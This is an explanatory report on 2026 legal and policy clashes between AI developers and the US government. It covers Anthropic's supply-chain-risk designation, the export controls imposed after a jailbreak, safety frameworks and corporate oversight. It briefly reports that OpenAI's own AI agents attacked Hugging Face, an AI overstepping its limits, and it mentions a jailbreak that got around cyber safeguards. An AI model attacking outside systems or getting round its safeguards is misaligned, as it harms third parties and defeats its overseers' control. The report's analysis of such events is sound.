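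| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the government's actions while the case went on | April 8: let the designation stand while the case went on |
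| Main ruling | August 27: mostly for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic without a trial. She held that Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the formal designation violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. She also held that the government violated the Fifth Amendment by penalizing the company without first giving it a chance to respond. She found that Anthropic didn't meet Section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the section didn't authorize Hegseth to order every defense contractor to stop doing business with the company.

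The government had little evidence for the designation. Its whole rationale was in Michael's four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the summer, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to models after delivering them. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust a company that had criticized it in the press. Anthropic lost a few claims, including one that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendors.

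The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict.

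In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic fell within the 2018 law. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority read "manipulate" to cover that kind of control over a product's design, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The two judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but they said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

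The difference in wording explains much of the split. A company that openly tells a customer what its product won't do is hardly an adversary subverting a system, but it can be a person who manipulates a product, if manipulating doesn't imply bad intent. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

The statutes' wording doesn't fully explain the courts' disagreement. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's First Amendment retaliation claim, which doesn't depend on either statute's definitions. Lin took the officials' insults as evidence that they wanted to make an example of a critic, but the majority thought that Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses gave the Pentagon reasonable grounds for worry. The courts also disagreed about process. Lin held that the government's procedural errors mattered. According to Anthropic's later petition, as reported in The Vanguard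 USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority treated procedural shortfalls as harmless because a proper procedure would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

The two courts also focused on different stages of a model's development and use. Lin emphasized that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model it has already delivered. Katsas was worried about the training before delivery, when Anthropic could design the next Claude to decline work that the Pentagon considers authorized. Both points can be true. But Lin also found that the military tests each new model before using it, which would give the military at least some chance to notice such refusals.

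The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department. It doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, then thought the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch.

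If the ruling stands, it could affect developers that have never had a dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI was reportedly comfortable with "all lawful uses" because its safeguards were inside the model, but the majority described training a model to decline requests as manipulation. Hegseth or a successor would still have to find that excluding OpenAI was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. But courts may defer heavily to such findings, so OpenAI's position might depend largely on whether officials continue to like it.

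### Should a company limit what an elected government's military can do?

The administration's main objection was that Anthropic had no right to set these limits. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. In a post quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*, Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary of state, said he was concerned with the broader premise about technology deeply embedded in the military, rather than the particular conditions.

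Apart from the insults, this is a serious argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but none of them chose Amodei. There is also a practical problem, which a Pentagon official described to Albergotti by saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." A military that runs on commercial software could end up with dozens of suppliers, each with its own list of acceptable missions, and commanders would have to remember which tool permits what.

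The reply is that declining to supply something isn't the same as commanding the armed forces. In his February statement, Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions." He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to impose ad hoc limits on the use of its technology. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could end the contract and buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. *Anthropic and the DoW* accepts that ending the contract would have been perfectly legitimate but finds no reason for the government to have gone further.

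A contract term is also not a law. Congress can give the president power to compel companies, and the Defense Production Act does so to some extent. Until the president uses such a power, a company can turn down an offer without defying the voters, just as an engineer can decline a job at the Pentagon.

The reply is weaker when the government has fewer alternatives. In February, Claude was one of very few models available for classified work, which is presumably why the Pentagon gave itself six months to replace it. Altman said most frontier developers shared the same red lines. If all of them did, the government couldn't buy a model for the prohibited uses anywhere, and a handful of executives would in effect be setting national policy. The reply would fail altogether if Anthropic had demanded a phone call during a missile attack. Officials and the company still disagree about whether it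 did, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies.

A related disagreement is about the word "lawful." Semafor's tech editor, Reed Albergotti, argued that Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself, because the Pentagon can't legally conduct domestic surveillance and a contract for all lawful uses would already have excluded it. Anthropic answered that the law has gaps. An agency might lawfully collect many separate pieces of information about Americans, and a model could combine them into something that Congress never considered. On this view, the clause barred surveillance that no statute prohibited. If Albergotti is right, Anthropic risked billions of dollars over a redundant clause, but it's then harder to explain why the Pentagon fought so hard to remove it. Officials said they were defending the principle.

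Lin found that the Pentagon knew the limits in advance and had other suppliers, and that Anthropic offered to leave. On those facts, the reply seems stronger than the objection. The objection works better as an argument that Congress should write the rules. Lawfare made that argument at the time, complaining that a defense secretary and a startup's chief executive were settling the terms for military AI by "bilateral haggling." Moving the decision from Amodei to Anthropic's board would not answer that complaint, because the public didn't elect the directors either.

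### The June export-control directive

In June, the government wanted Anthropic to stop selling a model that the company wanted to keep selling, so Anthropic could not say that it was merely declining to supply something.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June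 11.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday morning. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and offered no details beyond a "national security threat."

Officials wanted to speak to Amodei himself. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that they said they had been told he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic's spokesperson called "absolutely false." A person close to the company said officials first asked for him around noon and that he was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. In the meantime, Anthropic offered them other senior leaders.

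Neither side has said whether those other leaders could have agreed to withdraw the models. If only the chief executive can take a model down, missing a phone call can have the same effect as refusing when the deadline is 90 minutes, and officials may punish it as a refusal. But if several people can, officials may keep calling until one agrees.

Amodei eventually joined three calls with a shifting group of about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. He argued that the jailbreak was narrow and much less dangerous than one that would switch off all the safeguards. The officials didn't believe him. A White House official said that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof."

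Lutnick's letter imposing the export controls reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By 10 p.m., Anthropic had shut both models down for everyone, because it had no effective way to check its users' nationality. It said publicly that it disagreed with the decision.

Lutnick had warned in the letter that disobedience could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to Herrera and Nolan, who cite a copy that Bloomberg obtained. This confirms the reports of a criminal threat, but only a general one. Export law already carries such penalties, and these accounts include no report that officials threatened to prosecute Amodei or anyone else by name.

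Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's co-founders, was clearly a main negotiator in the talks that followed. Over the weekend he had several calls with Lutnick and Cairncross that lasted hours, according to *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026), which cites Politico. Anthropic then sent senior leaders with research and safeguards expertise to Washington. Some reports say Brown led the talks, but it isn't clear that he was in charge, because Amodei was also making calls that weekend, according to Herrera and Nolan. As in February, these accounts mention no role for the board or the trust.

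Those talks reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16. Lutnick made the first concession on June 26, when he allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The Commerce Department lifted the rest of the controls after 18 days. Zafar (2026) reported on July 1 in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had still not told Anthropic the reason for them.

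It's unclear whether Anthropic should have agreed on Friday morning. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day and that the government's response was disproportionate. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground." But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Hoefer (2026) pointed out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the letter was not public and that most of the evidence came secondhand from people with a stake in the story.

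Anthropic also had a strong financial reason not to recall its newest model. It had filed to sell shares to the public and had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. Amodei may have been right about the jailbreak. But if he was wrong, his refusal would have kept a dangerous product on the market while benefiting his own company. Capture can look like this even when the person sincerely believes his own argument.

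A director or safety officer with less at stake could have checked Amodei's judgment. That person would have needed to understand Amazon's report within about 90 minutes and have the authority to take the model down. Anthropic had people who understood the report, and it sent some of them to Washington that weekend. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether any of them could have overruled Amodei on Friday.

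## What can the general counsel refuse?

A general counsel probably couldn't have overruled Amodei that Friday either. General counsels work for the company, which makes its decisions through its officers and directors. According to the State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship* (2018), lawyers must ordinarily accept those decisions even if they think them unwise, and they have no authority to make policy decisions for the company, "including ones entailing serious risk." OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California's rules probably bind many of their lawyers.

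General counsel can always refuse to help with a demand themselves, and sometimes they must. They also tend to control the process for handling demands, because officials and colleagues expect the legal department to say whether a demand is valid.

### What the professional rules require

Most states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Model Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to help a client do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. The lawyer may still explain the consequences of doing it and help the client test in good faith whether a law is valid. California's version is broader and covers violations of "any law, rule, or ruling of a tribunal."

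The rule can restrain a company whether it wants to comply with a demand or refuse it. If an official asks informally for messages that privacy law protects, a California lawyer can't knowingly help hand them over, even if that would only be a civil violation. If a judge has ordered the handover and the chief executive wants to ignore the order, the lawyer can appeal or ask for a delay but can't help defy it.

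The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023) requires a company's lawyer to act if someone at the company is violating the law, or a legal duty to the company, in a way that is likely to injure the company substantially. The lawyer must normally take the matter to someone more senior and, if necessary, to the company's highest authority, which the North Carolina State Bar says is ordinarily the board.

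This rule covers only injury to the company. Suppose the chief executive agrees to the Monday letter and sends the agency a model without safeguards. If that is lawful, the general counsel has no duty under the rule to tell the board, however dangerous it may be for everyone else. But the State Bar of California lets lawyers take any sufficiently important matter to the board when they reasonably believe this is best for the company. The general counsel can use that permission to tell the directors about the letter.

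States differ on what a lawyer can do if the board insists on breaking the law. The American Bar Association's model rule lets the lawyer tell outsiders if the violation is clear and the lawyer has good reason to believe it is reasonably certain to cause the company substantial harm. California's Rule 1.13 doesn't, although a separate rule lets lawyers disclose a crime that they think is likely to kill or seriously hurt someone. The D.C. Bar also declined to expand what company lawyers may disclose. So a general counsel in San Francisco who thought the board was approving illegal surveillance could object and then resign, but usually couldn't tell a reporter about it.

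The D.C. Bar Rules of Professional Conduct Review Committee's *Final Report for Public Comment* (2026) reproduces the American Bar Association's text of Rule 1.16, which requires lawyers to withdraw if continuing would make them break the law or their professional rules. It also lets them withdraw if the client insists on something they find "repugnant" or fundamentally disagree with. An outside lawyer can drop one client and keep the rest, but a general counsel has only one client, so withdrawing completely means losing the job. The chief executive can then find another lawyer.

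Listed companies are subject to another rule, which Congress ordered in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (2012), which regulates US securities markets, requires lawyers who practice before it to report evidence of a "material violation" to the company's chief legal officer. That officer must look into it and, unless there was no violation, take all reasonable steps to make the company respond properly. If the company doesn't, the lawyer who made the report must take it to the board's audit committee, another committee of outside directors, or the whole board.

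This rule, known as Part 205, covers serious breaches of securities law and of directors' and officers' duties, along with similar violations. It applies at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, and at companies with a pending registration statement, which may include Anthropic now that it has filed to sell shares. An executive who secretly traded customers' data for an official's favor could trigger a report by breaching his duty, but a board's informed decision to accept a lawful contract term almost certainly wouldn't. Part 205 also lets lawyers report some violations to the Commission, though a lawyer who thinks another part of the government is behind the violation may not want to.

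### How the lawyers handle a request for a customer's data

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their policies for government requests for user data. Suppose an FBI agent wants to read someone's conversations with ChatGPT.

Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), the agent must file the request through an online portal, and the company then checks the agent's authority. A subpoena is enough for a name or payment details, but conversations require a search warrant or its equivalent. The request must also identify the account, the kinds of records and the period they cover. If the user lives in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, an Irish subsidiary holds the account, and the FBI must generally go through the Irish authorities.

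The next job is to narrow the request. OpenAI provides only the data that the legal document specifies. Anthropic promises in its *Government Requests Report* to "challenge or reject" requests that are too broad, too vague or otherwise legally deficient. When an agency wants data about a business customer, Anthropic generally tells it to ask that customer first, which leaves the customer's lawyers to decide whether to object.

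Both companies also promise to notify the user unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason not to, such as an emergency. OpenAI says it notifies the user before disclosing anything, so the user has a chance to object. If the company still thinks the demand is invalid, its lawyers can ask a court to narrow it or set it aside. Neither policy commits the company to going to court in any particular case.

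In an emergency, either company may disclose data without legal process if it believes someone could die or suffer serious physical harm. Officials can abuse this part of the procedure most easily, because a frightening story can get them data without a warrant. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

The table shows how many requests each company received and, in brackets, how many led to disclosure. The figures come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, the equivalent report for late 2024, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and Anthropic's report.

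| Company and period | Account information | Content of conversations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 (not given) | 146 (not given) | 28 (not given) |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 (0) |

Anthropic was still listing the second half of 2025 as its latest period when it updated Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) in July.

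OpenAI disclosed nothing in about a third of the requests for account information in late 2025, and Anthropic disclosed nothing in 13 out of 20. Not all of these were necessarily refusals. The company may have had no matching account, or the agency may have withdrawn the request, and the reports don't separate these cases from refusals. Warrants for conversations usually succeeded, as expected, since a judge had already approved them.

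The figures leave out national security demands, which the companies are allowed to report only in ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic received between 0 and 99 in all of 2024.

Neither company's policy names the officer who approves a disclosure or specifies when the general counsel or chief executive must be consulted. OpenAI received nearly 800 requests in the first half of 2026, more than four a day, so its general counsel presumably delegates most of them. Both policies are about user data, so a request for a model's weights would fall outside them, and whoever opened the Monday letter might have no written procedure to follow.

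### Yahoo goes to the secret court

In 2007, the US government served Yahoo with surveillance directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded Section 702 and, like it, allowed surveillance without a warrant for each target. Yahoo refused, and in November the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to compel it. The company's lawyers argued that the surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

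Judge Reggie Walton ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. Yahoo appealed and asked to delay compliance until the appeal was decided, but the court refused. The government threatened fines of $250,000 a day, fifty times the daily fine Lavabit later faced, and Yahoo began complying in May. It lost the appeal in August.

Yahoo's lawyers delayed the surveillance by about six months and made the government defend it before two courts. The appeals court accepted that Yahoo could assert its customers' Fourth Amendment rights, which mattered because the customers didn't know about the directives and couldn't sue. An AI developer that received such a directive could use the same argument. But Yahoo had to comply before its appeal was over, so the government would already have had three months of data even if Yahoo had won.

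Yahoo fought one government demand in court, but that didn't commit it to fighting the next. In 2015, it scanned its customers' incoming email for the government without going to court.

### Qwest asks for legal process

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency asked American phone companies for their customers' call records without a court order. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest, a carrier based in Denver, had refused. Qwest's lawyers had reportedly suggested that the agency go to the surveillance court, or at least get a letter of authorization from the Attorney General's office, but the agency declined to do either.

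It isn't clear who at Qwest made the decision. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive until June 2002, said in 2006 that Nacchio had asked whether the agency had a warrant or other legal process, learned that it didn't, and told his staff to refuse. Nacchio was by then facing insider-trading charges and had reasons to want an account that made him look good.

A draft report by the agency's inspector general, leaked in 2013, describes a different sequence of events at a company it doesn't name. It was probably Qwest, because the agency wanted the records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, which was in Qwest's territory. According to the draft, the chief executive agreed to cooperate in February 2002, talks continued into 2003, and the general counsel then decided against cooperating.

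If that is right, a general counsel stopped something a chief executive had accepted. But Nacchio had left by then, and his successor may have been willing to take the lawyer's advice. The two accounts could also describe different requests.

Other carriers took part in the agency's surveillance programs, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits against them. In July 2008 Congress told courts to dismiss such cases if the Attorney General certified that the company had acted on a proper legal basis. For the programs after September 11, that basis could be a written request stating that the president had authorized the activity and that it was lawful. The courts then dismissed the main cases, so the carriers that had cooperated were mostly no worse off legally than Qwest.

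This makes a general counsel's demand for written authority less protective than it sounds. The letter could be wrong about the law and still get the company out of a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a chief executive to comply as soon as the right official has signed something, which protects the company but not its customers. Developers' lawyers will remember that Congress has shielded companies this way before, though developers can't count on it doing so again.

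Yahoo's lawyers fought harder than Qwest's and still lost, mainly because Yahoo faced a statutory directive, while Qwest faced a request that it only had to keep refusing.

### How far can the general counsel push?

Asking for written authority is the easiest useful step a general counsel can take. The lawyer could write back to the agency and ask which law it is relying on, who approved the demand and whether it is an order. If the demand is only a request, the agency may have to admit it. A chief executive who had made a private deal with an official would also find it harder to present the demand to the board as routine.

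The agency can also respond by issuing an order, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic within hours in June. Going to court may be too slow to prevent damage, since Anthropic's March injunction came almost a month after agencies had begun cutting it off. The June dispute ended with an agreement. DW reports that Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity, while Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls.

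A general counsel's resistance may also end sooner, because the company, as the client, can dismiss its lawyer at any time and for any reason. The chief executive can often make that decision, unless the company's bylaws or the board reserve it. The chief executive can also ask an outside law firm for a more favorable opinion, and firms may be wary of opposing the government since President Trump issued executive orders against several of them in 2025.

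Under Rule 1.13, a general counsel who reasonably believes they were fired for reporting a violation must make sure the board knows about the dismissal. This duty doesn't apply to a lawyer fired only for calling a lawful deal reckless.

A board could give the general counsel much more power. It could require the general counsel's written consent before any weights or customer data go to a government, and let only the board dismiss the general counsel. It could also authorize the general counsel in advance to challenge certain demands in court without asking the chief executive. California's rules allow this kind of advance permission, although the client can revoke it at any time. The general counsel could then block a government demand, but could also hold up a lawful safety test out of excessive caution.

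None of this would help against a valid order that the courts have upheld. The general counsel can't help the company disobey it, and will probably have to take the matter to the board if the chief executive wants to disobey it.

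## Can safety and security leaders block compliance?

In the Monday letter example, the company's rules let the head of security hold up the transfer of the weights. Real safety and security leaders have less formal authority, and most of it comes from their company's safety framework, a published procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes that decision or shares it. Google DeepMind doesn't name who makes it.

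### What the safety frameworks give them

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk and recommends | Internal experts | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff | Unnamed teams across the company |
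| Who approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone he designates | An unnamed governance body |
| Who can overrule them | The board, under its general authority | The board | Not specified |
| Would a demand to remove safeguards start a review? | Probably, if it comes as a major contract | Probably, if the model is dangerous in one of three areas | Not clearly |

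Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, seems to have the most authority of any safety leader at these companies. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company can proceed. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. If both must agree, the officer can block a decision. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them and doesn't specify who appoints and dismisses the officer, so a chief executive might be able to overcome a block by replacing the officer. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder, took the post in 2024. A founder is harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, but he also has a lot of money at stake in the company.

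The chief executive can't relax the policy by himself. He and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also publishes regular assessments of its models, called Risk Reports, and both the board and the trust must approve any that rely heavily on the dangers other developers' models already pose. The chief executive would therefore need both bodies to agree before he could argue in such a report that giving an agency the bare model was acceptable because a rival had already done so.

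The Monday letter might never lead to a Risk Report, though. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and does an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A model without its safeguards is more dangerous, but Anthropic could reasonably say it is no more capable. The officer's contract review would probably catch a formal agreement with the agency, but it might miss a request made by phone. Anthropic has also promised to keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its current ones, but those already allow exemptions for trusted users, and a defense agency would be an obvious candidate.

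The scaling policy also covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats, and leaves other harms to the usage policy. The two limits that the Pentagon wanted to delete in the February dispute were in the usage policy, so the officer could have reviewed the new contract and still found no clear rule in the scaling policy against "all lawful uses." The scaling policy doesn't settle the June question either. The officer approves deployments, but it isn't clear whether he could have reversed one alone while officials were trying to reach Amodei.

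OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less formal authority, but the conditions that trigger its involvement are better. The chief executive or his designee appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and makes all the final decisions. He can also decide without the group, which the framework says does not have the ability to "filibuster." The board can reverse his decision. OpenAI didn't name the group's members when it published the framework, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. This makes it harder for officials to pressure the members, but also harder for outsiders to notice if the chief executive replaces a stubborn one.

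The framework applies to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights. Giving an agency a copy without safeguards would therefore probably need a review if the model could seriously help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. The group itself decides unclear cases. A demand to use ChatGPT for domestic surveillance wouldn't obviously fall within any of those areas. Even after reviewing a demand for a copy without safeguards, the group might recommend handing it over, because OpenAI can count the recipients' trustworthiness as a safeguard.

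These arrangements are changing. In late July 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had evaluated the most severe risks, and divided the work among other teams, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The framework stayed in force, but OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The breach was an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

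OpenAI's safety leaders did stop work that month. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said training runs had to meet stricter requirements before continuing: "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads," according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. But there is no sign that Altman wanted the runs to continue. The episode shows that safety leaders can halt expensive work when the chief executive supports them. Halting it would be much harder if he had already promised an agency the result.

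Google's process is the hardest to assess. Google DeepMind (2025) required "the appropriate corporate governance body" to approve a safety case (a written argument that the risks are acceptably low) before the general release of a model with critical capabilities. It didn't identify the body. The April 2026 version added a section on governance, but a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, complained in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

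A demand to loosen safeguards might not trigger Google's process. After a model's first release, Google requires a new assessment of a later version only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and this change could undermine the case for accepting its risks. Google can also skip the assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers if the responsible body agrees. An official could argue that a release to one government agency qualifies. The counterargument is that a safety case built on certain safeguards stops being valid once they are removed, and Google promised in 2025 to keep reviewing safety cases after release.

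### The people who have to carry out the order

A safety leader without a formal veto may still be able to delay compliance, because a chief executive can't do the technical work alone. To satisfy the Monday letter, employees have to release the weights, build the version without safeguards, and approve putting it on the agency's computers. If the company's systems require two people to act at each step, one person's refusal stops the work until the company finds a replacement.

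Both Anthropic and OpenAI have described controls of this kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for legal compliance, lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased model weights. Anthropic described a similar control in a non-binding plan from October 2024, which it keeps on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Under that plan, temporary access to weights would require a stated reason and another employee's approval.

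The companies designed these controls mainly to stop thieves. If the chief executive openly decides to comply, he can tell the approvers to approve and replace them if they refuse. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the attackers that its security standard at the time had to withstand. It reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model didn't add much to the dangers the standard addressed. That may be right about theft, but an agency hoping to get the weights without asking the company would want those same employees.

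A two-person rule is more useful against a chief executive who wants to keep the deal quiet, because he has to involve people who may object, tell a director or testify about it later. Anthropic recommends going further once AI systems can automate most AI research, when it thinks every frontier developer will probably need controls that stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO," from getting around the rules on how they may use models. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by insiders. Those logs could expose a secret retraining job, as long as somebody outside the chief executive's control reads them.

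How long staff can delay also depends on what the agency wants. When the FBI wanted new software from Apple in 2016, writing it would have taken the company's engineers weeks. Retraining a frontier model to stop refusing would also take specialists and computing time. Switching off a separate filter that checks users' requests would take much less. The Pentagon's February demand concerned only contract terms, so it required no work from engineers, and they could not have stopped Amodei from agreeing.

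Employees who block a binding order take a personal risk. A federal injunction against a company also binds employees who know about it, and the Defense Production Act's penalties could apply to them too. They can generally quit instead, which is safer for them but leaves the company free to replace them. If Anthropic's staff think compliance would break the scaling policy, they can also report it, anonymously if they prefer. The board must hear promptly about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but Anthropic has to investigate first, and that could easily take longer than the agency's deadline.

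### Yahoo's email scanning in 2015

Yahoo complied with a secret government demand without involving its security chief, Alex Stamos. Reuters reported in October 2016, citing former employees, that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for a set of characters that US intelligence officials had supplied. The software stored matching messages for the government to collect.

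Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and its general counsel, Ron Bell, handled the demand. According to Reuters, Mayer and other executives decided against a court fight partly because they expected to lose, as Yahoo had in 2008. Some employees thought the company could have won. Mayer and Bell gave the work to Yahoo's email engineers and did not involve the security team. The security team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in.

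When Stamos learned that Mayer had authorized the program, he resigned. He reportedly told his staff that he had been left out of a decision that hurt users' security, and that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored messages. In June 2015 he announced that he was moving to Facebook, without mentioning the scanning. It became public more than a year later.

Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems," which left open whether it had existed earlier. The New York Times then reported that Yahoo had acted under an order from a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The government was looking for a digital signature it associated with a state-sponsored terrorist group. The Times said Yahoo had adapted a system that already scanned email for spam, malware and child sexual abuse images, and that the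 collection had since ended. Neither report suggests that Stamos's resignation ended the collection.

Stamos had no chance to block the program before it started, because Mayer could get the work done without him. Any two-person rule has this weakness if the chief executive can choose the two people. OpenAI's framework calls for multi-person approval of changes to critical infrastructure for its more dangerous models, but two cooperative engineers could give that approval. A rule that required the security chief's own approval would have brought the demand to Stamos earlier. He couldn't lawfully have overridden a court order, but he could have argued for an appeal and probably had his team fix the flaw.

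An AI developer could easily carry out a similar demand. Developers already run automated monitors over conversations to catch misuse, and a few engineers could perhaps adapt one to look for whatever an agency named. Yahoo's security team noticed the program, which suggests that safety leaders should be able to inspect the company's systems even when they have no say in a decision.

### The staff protests of February and March 2026

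Before Anthropic's deadline, Google and OpenAI employees wrote an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," asking their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. On the day of the deadline, the press counted more than 300 signatures from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI. By the following Monday, close to 900 people had signed, about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI.

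OpenAI announced its own agreement on the night of the deadline despite the letter. On Monday, March 2, however, Altman said the two sides were adding to it. The new terms barred intentional use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans and required a further contract change before intelligence agencies such as the NSA could use the models. Altman admitted he had rushed the original announcement.

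Employees may have helped bring about that change, but it's hard to tell how much, because customers were also canceling their ChatGPT subscriptions that weekend and outside lawyers were publicly criticizing the contract's wording. Altman kept the agreement itself, so at most the protest got OpenAI better terms.

On March 7 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the agreement. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were lines that deserved more deliberation than they got. She also called her objection a governance concern, because OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its safeguards. OpenAI defended the agreement, and no one reported that her departure changed it further. Kalinowski ran robotics, so the company probably didn't need her consent for a contract about language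 models.

The letter seems to have had even less effect at Google, where most of the signatures came from. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly required Google to help adjust its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request. Hundreds of employees had just urged Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. If the report is right, Google agreed in advance to the kind of demand that its safety framework doesn't clearly cover.

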